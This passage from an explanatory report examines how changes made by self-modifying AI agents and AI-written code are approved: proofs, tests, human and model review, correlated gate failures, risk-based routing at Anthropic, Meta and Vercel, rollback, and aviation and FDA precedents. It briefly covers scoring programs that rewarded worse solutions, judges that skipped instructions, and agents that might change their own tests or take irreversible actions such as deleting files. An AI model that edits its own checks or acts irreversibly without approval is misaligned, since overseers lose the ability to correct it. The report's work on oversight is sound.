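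The Red Queen Gödel Machine follows a similar route when it compares reviewers on examples with known answers. Iacob and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse a replacement can be. Let $Q$ be a reviewer's true score on these examples, and suppose every measured score is within $\eta$ of the true one. If the system chooses the reviewer with the highest measured score,

$$Q(\text{new}) \ge Q(\text{old}) - 2\eta,$$

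so with a measurement error of up to three points, the replacement could be as much as six points worse. Replacing a reviewer also means judging old work again. If the system considers a replacement only when the number of evaluations has doubled, this extra work is at most twice the total evaluation budget. If it did so after every evaluation, the work would grow with the square of the budget.

Ganesan tried to automate the approval of new scoring programs. Normally, a scoring program written by an agent has no effect until a person approves it. In the automated version, the kernel first runs the program on cases with known answers. A second agent then tries to find invalid solutions that the program accepts. After the search for a solution, a third agent that has never seen the scoring program checks the result with its own code. In the first of three trials, the second agent found that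 the task's supposed record was out of date, which prevented a false claim of discovery.

In the second trial, none of these checks caught that worse solutions scored higher. The task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible. The known record of 180 comparisons scored 0.455, an inferior solution with 186 scored 1.0, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. The checks had confirmed that the program recognised valid solutions, but did not test whether it gave better solutions higher scores. Ganesan had made the same mistake himself in the chip experiment, but noticed it before any agent ran. He now proposes testing the order of the scores as well.

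## Combining the three: cost, coverage and undoing mistakes

Proofs, tests and reviews miss different faults and cost different amounts, so an organisation can combine them or use different ones for different changes. The table compares them, with separate columns for human and model review.

| | Proof | Tests | Human review | Model review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What approval establishes | The code meets its specification on every permitted input | The code did what the tests require on the inputs they ran | A person with the power to block the change accepted it | The model found no fault serious enough to block the change |
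| Cost and delay per change | Milliseconds to check a short proof, up to two years of work to repair a large one by hand | Seconds for a few small tests, tens of thousands of paired runs to detect a two-point gain | About an hour per 400 lines, after a wait of hours or days | About 20 minutes and \$15 to \$25 |
| False acceptance, measured examples | None, if the specification and trusted base are right | 11% and 26% of wrong solutions | Reviewers missed two thirds of known vulnerabilities | 10% and 21% of failures |
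| False rejection, measured examples | 52% of correct programs | 50% and 24% of correct solutions | 32% of changes that projects had already merged | 21% and 65% of successes |
| Best suited to | Rewrites that should keep behaviour the same, and small functions with a settled requirement | Fixes, prompts and tools whose effect somebody can measure | Changes of purpose, and changes to specifications or gates | A first check of every change, especially if a fault depends on code outside the diff |

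The percentages come from experiments on different kinds of work, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. The proof figure comes from *VeriContest*, where a model failed to prove about half of the correct programs it received. The test figures are for suites written by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The model-review figures are for Wang and Qi's airline judge and the last reviewer in the DeepSWE experiment. The price and duration come from Anthropic's review service. The wait for human review varies most. In Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), the median wait for a first review was often hours, while reviews took more than ten days on average at the firms Chen and Stratton studied.

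### When two gates miss the same changes

The earlier formula for two reviewers with equal miss rates extends to two gates that accept different shares $a_1$ and $a_2$ of the bad changes. If a change needs both approvals and $\rho$ is again the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

$$a_1 a_2 + \rho\sqrt{a_1(1-a_1)\,a_2(1-a_2)}.$$

If the first gate accepts 10% of bad changes, the second accepts 20%, and their errors are independent, 2% of bad changes pass both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 8% do. If the second gate accepts every bad change the first accepts, 10% pass both and the second gate adds nothing. The overlap can also be smaller than it would be with independent errors, and if the gates never accept the same bad change, none get through. This is a good reason to combine different methods instead of running the same one twice.

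Even different methods can miss the same fault. A test suite with only short conversations and a reviewer who reads only the diff could both pass the faulty trimming routine.

Two gates also reject more good changes than one. If one gate rejects 10% of good changes and the other independently rejects 15%, together they reject 23.5%. Putting the cheaper gate first saves money because the second then checks only the changes that the first passed. The example gate in the first section passed 475 of 1,000 proposals, so a person reviewing after it would read fewer than half of them.

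### Why independence needs testing

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and choosing the output by a vote among the versions. The calculated gain in reliability depended on the assumption that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities worked separately from one specification to write a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

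Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of limited numerical precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. One of Knight and Leveson's explanations is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification. Supporters of the voting method criticised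 the study, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had described it inaccurately.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They varied the model, the harness and the programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still helped considerably, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed.

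Both experiments tested programs, and approval steps could behave differently. But a reviewer and a test writer also work from the same description of what a change should do, so an ambiguity can mislead both. Two checks may therefore fail together even if they work differently. For this reason, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) uses separate measures for how differently programs are written and whether they fail on the same inputs.

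An organisation can measure the overlap between two gates' errors by running both gates on changes known to be bad. If one gate accepts 10% of 200 such changes and the other accepts 20%, about four should pass both gates if their errors are independent. If 14 pass both, the combination lets 7% through.

Measuring the combined error rate directly becomes impractical when it has to be very low. By the 3/n limit, showing that two gates together accept fewer than 1 in 10,000 bad changes takes about 30,000 bad changes without a miss. Butler and Finelli argued similarly in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the reliability such software needs, and they considered the informal arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it.

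### How the Claude Code team routes changes

Applying every gate to every change would be slow and expensive, so some companies decide how much checking a change needs from its estimated risk. On the Claude Code team, an agent runs the tests before anyone opens a pull request, and a second agent reviews the diff without the first one's conversation history. Automated tests, a model review and a separate security review follow, and a failed test or an unresolved finding blocks the merge. A classifier then decides how many people must approve the change. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the team's own account, lists three levels:

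| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind an off switch | None |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, caching, the automatic updater, system prompts | One |
| High | The riskiest code and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can trigger human review even when the risk level doesn't require it. System prompts are in the middle group, so an edit like the airline agent's "confirm before any cancellation" would need one human approval even though it is a single line.

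Before a change merges, the system reruns all the checks on the latest main code with the change applied, because two changes that work separately can fail together. New behaviour usually goes to Anthropic's employees first, behind a switch that engineers can turn off without releasing a new version.

According to Wang, merged changes more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. Total reverts may still have risen, since twice as many changes at 60% of the old rate would mean 20% more reverts. The team wants most changes to need at most one person, who can be the author, without an increase in reverts or incidents. @IT reports that no mechanism yet tightens approvals automatically when those rates rise, and that the engineers want one before they let more changes merge without a person.

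The team also tests its model reviewer to see which bugs it misses. It collected past changes that caused incidents or needed reverting, asked engineers to identify each bug, and runs the reviewer on this set every day.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. About 59% of the code the reviewer kept flagging had been there since the first round, so the reviewer was finding old bugs a few at a time. After the team changed its rules for repeat reviews, the average number of reviews before a change passed fell from 2.08 to 1.32.

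An agent often makes these repairs before the change's author returns, as *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes. This saves time, but a repaired change is a new candidate for approval. The automated checks can run again, while a person who approved the earlier version has to read the new part.

### Merging without human review at Meta and Vercel

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that lets some changes merge without a human reviewer. A machine-learning model first estimates the chance that a change will cause a production incident. Agent-written changes typically qualify only if they are among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if they come from a trusted runbook (a stored set of instructions for one kind of change). Changes written by people must be among the safest 5% by default. A language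 model then reads the change. It can approve the change only if its confidence score is at least 8 out of 10 and every part of the change belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code.

A runbook's changes can merge automatically only if the runbook has caused no incidents in the previous 60 days and has had few reverts and few rejections by people. Meta excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that agents don't change the test infrastructure without human oversight. Approved agent-written changes wait for a set period, during which a person can still reject them.

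By the 3/n limit, a runbook with 1,000 changes and no incidents could still have a true incident rate of up to 0.3%. At the highest daily limit for one runbook, 2,000 changes, that rate would mean six incidents a day. The runbook's record also becomes less relevant when Meta replaces the model that carries out the instructions.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Changes it reviewed caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reverted them at one third the rate. Both rates count every change RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it did not merge, so the rates among merged changes could be higher. The paper reports that median review time was 35% lower than for changes reviewed by people. It also reports that the median time to close a change was more than 330% lower, which is impossible because a time cannot fall by more than 100%.

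The web company Vercel introduced a simpler system for a codebase that receives over 400 pull requests a week. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that people had previously approved more than half of the changes without comment, and 18% in under five minutes. A language model now labels each change as high or low risk for about five cents. Changes to payments or security should count as high risk and need human review, while styling and documentation changes should count as low risk.

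Vercel first ran the classifier without acting on its labels, then showed the labels to engineers, and finally let low-risk changes merge without review. It had decided in advance to stop if the revert rate rose above three times its usual 1.7%. Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, and two of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed anyway. The only rollback linked to an incident involved a change that the classifier had marked as high risk and a person had approved.

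Human review of the risky changes seems to have improved. Reviewers handled about five pull requests a week, down from 13, and security concerns appeared in 27.2% of reviews of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%.

### What low revert rates leave unproved

These companies chose low-risk changes for automatic approval, so they would expect fewer failures among them even if the automatic review caught nothing. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If $h$ is the incident rate for all changes, the rates in the two groups are

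$$\frac{0.6h}{0.1} = 6h \quad \text{(flagged)}, \qquad \frac{0.4h}{0.9} \approx 0.44h \quad \text{(not flagged)}.$$

If nobody reviewed any changes, the unflagged ones would cause incidents at about one thirteenth of the flagged group's rate. A stricter threshold could widen that gap, so selecting lower-risk changes might explain much of RADAR's factor of fifty. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that assignment to RADAR was not random.

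Vercel compared low-risk changes with other low-risk changes, which is fairer, but engineers chose whether to ask for a review and may have done so when they were less sure of a change. The sample is also small. If the unreviewed changes had the same 0.39% revert rate as the reviewed ones, there would be a 7% chance of seeing no reverts among 671. Vercel's own upper limit for the unreviewed group is 0.6%, so skipping review could still make reverts somewhat more common. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports no reverts in a pilot of just over 100 changes, but a revert rate of up to about 3% would still be plausible.

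A better experiment would send a random half of the low-risk changes to human reviewers. It would need about 5,800 changes in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the revert rate from 0.4% to 0.8%. Vercel would take at least 29 weeks to collect that many at 400 changes a week. RADAR has reviewed 25,000 changes in a day, so Meta could collect enough very quickly.

Even a random experiment would miss faults that never lead to a revert. If the faulty trimming routine took effect, the agent would sometimes forget instructions in long conversations, and users might blame the model. Experts who inspected a random sample of automatically approved changes would find some of these faults.

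The classifier can also put a dangerous change in the wrong group. Vercel's marked 93% of changes affecting data integrity as high risk, so the other 7% could merge without human review. The trimming change would be particularly easy to misjudge because the faster routine looks like a refactor (a change to how code is organised but not to what it does). Vercel counts refactors as low risk, and Meta's model treats them as safe. Vercel's classifier also marks a change as low risk if it finds no evidence of danger in the diff, and this diff doesn't show why the first message matters. A change that is supposed to preserve behaviour should therefore count as low risk only after a proof that it does, or at least a comparison with the current version that includes long conversations.

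### Keeping the old version

Every gate sometimes approves a bad change, so the cost of a mistake depends on how easily somebody can undo it. Wang and Qi propose a rule for when a change may take effect without human sign-off. Let $g = 0$ if the platform has kept the old version, so that undoing the change only means putting it back. Let $g = 1$ if someone or something has to write the undo and get it approved. With $\sigma$ for verifier strength and $\sigma_{\min}$ for the lowest strength the operator accepts, the rule is

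$$g = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sigma \ge \sigma_{\min}.$$

If nobody has measured one of these quantities, the platform refuses to let the change run unattended.

Wang and Qi argue that a strong approval gate and an easy way to undo changes cannot substitute for each other. If the old version is gone, the fix for a mistake has to pass the same gate that let the mistake through. If undoing is easy but the gate is weak, the platform will keep replacing versions without improving the agent.

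On their platform, changes to prompts, tool definitions and skills can run unattended. The platform also keeps old model weights, but a person must approve weight updates because they depend on the kind of model judge that silently failed to apply part of its instructions. The rule doesn't give a general value for $\sigma_{\min}$. In Wang and Qi's data, the gate began to select worse changes when the strength fell below a threshold between 0.41 and 0.56, depending on how many runs it averaged for each candidate.

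### What a rollback restores

Wang and Qi tested the rule's first condition by changing the system prompt of a simulated airline agent. The agent does not always behave the same way, so they first ran the unchanged agent twice. The two runs had the same outcome on 95% of 20 test tasks. After they changed the prompt and then restored the saved version, the agent again matched its original outcomes on 95% of the tasks.

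They then hid the old prompt and had a model write an undo. Its three attempts matched the original agent on 75%, 83% and 90% of 30 other tasks. Two runs of the unchanged agent matched each other on 98%. The gate rejected all three attempts, so without a saved copy the platform would have kept the changed prompt until a person intervened. The three attempts were very similar, so they are weak evidence about other ways of writing an undo.

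Even a perfect rollback doesn't undo the effects a change had while it was live. Wang and Qi ran three approved changes on 50 tasks each. Outcomes differed from the original agent's on 24%, 28% and 24% of tasks, compared with 8% between two runs of the unchanged agent. On average, the changes altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation, or about one customer in six. In total, 20 outcomes went from success to failure and 18 from failure to success, so the average score hardly moved. A gate that compares only average scores would miss almost all of these differences.

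If the same share held for an agent with 1,000 conversations a day, a change that stayed live for three days would alter about 510 outcomes. If the new version handled only 5% of conversations during those three days, it would alter about 26. Gradual releases like the Claude Code team's limit damage that a rollback cannot repair.

Wang and Qi's rule covers only whether the agent itself can return to its old state. An unattended change that lets an agent delete files could satisfy the rule, because the old tool definition is easy to restore. Restoring it would not bring back the deleted files, though. Wang and Qi say a platform must track such effects at the point where the agent's tools act. Requiring human approval before an agent gains the power to do anything irreversible would close this gap.

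Rollback is also harder if the agent has been changing itself. A faulty version may have written memory notes, tests and later proposals before anybody noticed the fault, and restoring the old prompt leaves these in place. The saved copy should include the agent's memory and tests, and every change approved since the fault has to go through the gate again. The sealed audit that Guo and colleagues tested does part of this, because it keeps the old tests along with the old program. Wang and Qi tested only prompt changes in a simulation, so how well their rule works for tools, skills or weights is unknown.

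### Precedents in aviation and medicine

Aviation already uses part of this approach. DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software, requires more evidence when a failure could do more harm. Software whose failure could cause a crash has to meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 for software whose failure would have only minor effects.

The supplement DO-333, published in 2011, lets developers meet some of these objectives with formal analysis instead of reviews or tests. They must show that the method is sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false, and justify the assumptions behind each analysis. Airbus had already replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs when it developed software for the A380.

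DO-333 also addresses incomplete specifications. Developers who rely on tests have to measure how much of the code the tests ran. Those who use proofs instead have to show that the analysis covers each requirement fully, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains nothing beyond what is required. If the proof is about the source code, they must also show that the compiled program keeps the proved properties. Some tests on the real hardware are still required, because a proof about code can't rule out a faulty processor or sensor.

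The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a precedent for approving a procedure once and then using it for many changes. Manufacturers normally need a new FDA review before they make a significant change to a medical device. A law passed in December 2022 lets them submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, and software can install some of them automatically. If a change fails the plan's tests, the manufacturer must not install it.

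The risk assessment must compare the changed device with the version that has none of the planned changes and consider the changes' combined effect. This helps prevent bio-creep, the build-up of small losses.

A self-changing agent would fit such a plan only if its operators could describe in advance what it may change. This is feasible for changes such as faster versions of existing functions, where the test is a proof that the new version equals the old one. It is much harder when the agent looks for its own weaknesses and invents new tools to fix them. Under the FDA's scheme, a significant change outside the plan needs a new submission, and a change to the plan generally does too.
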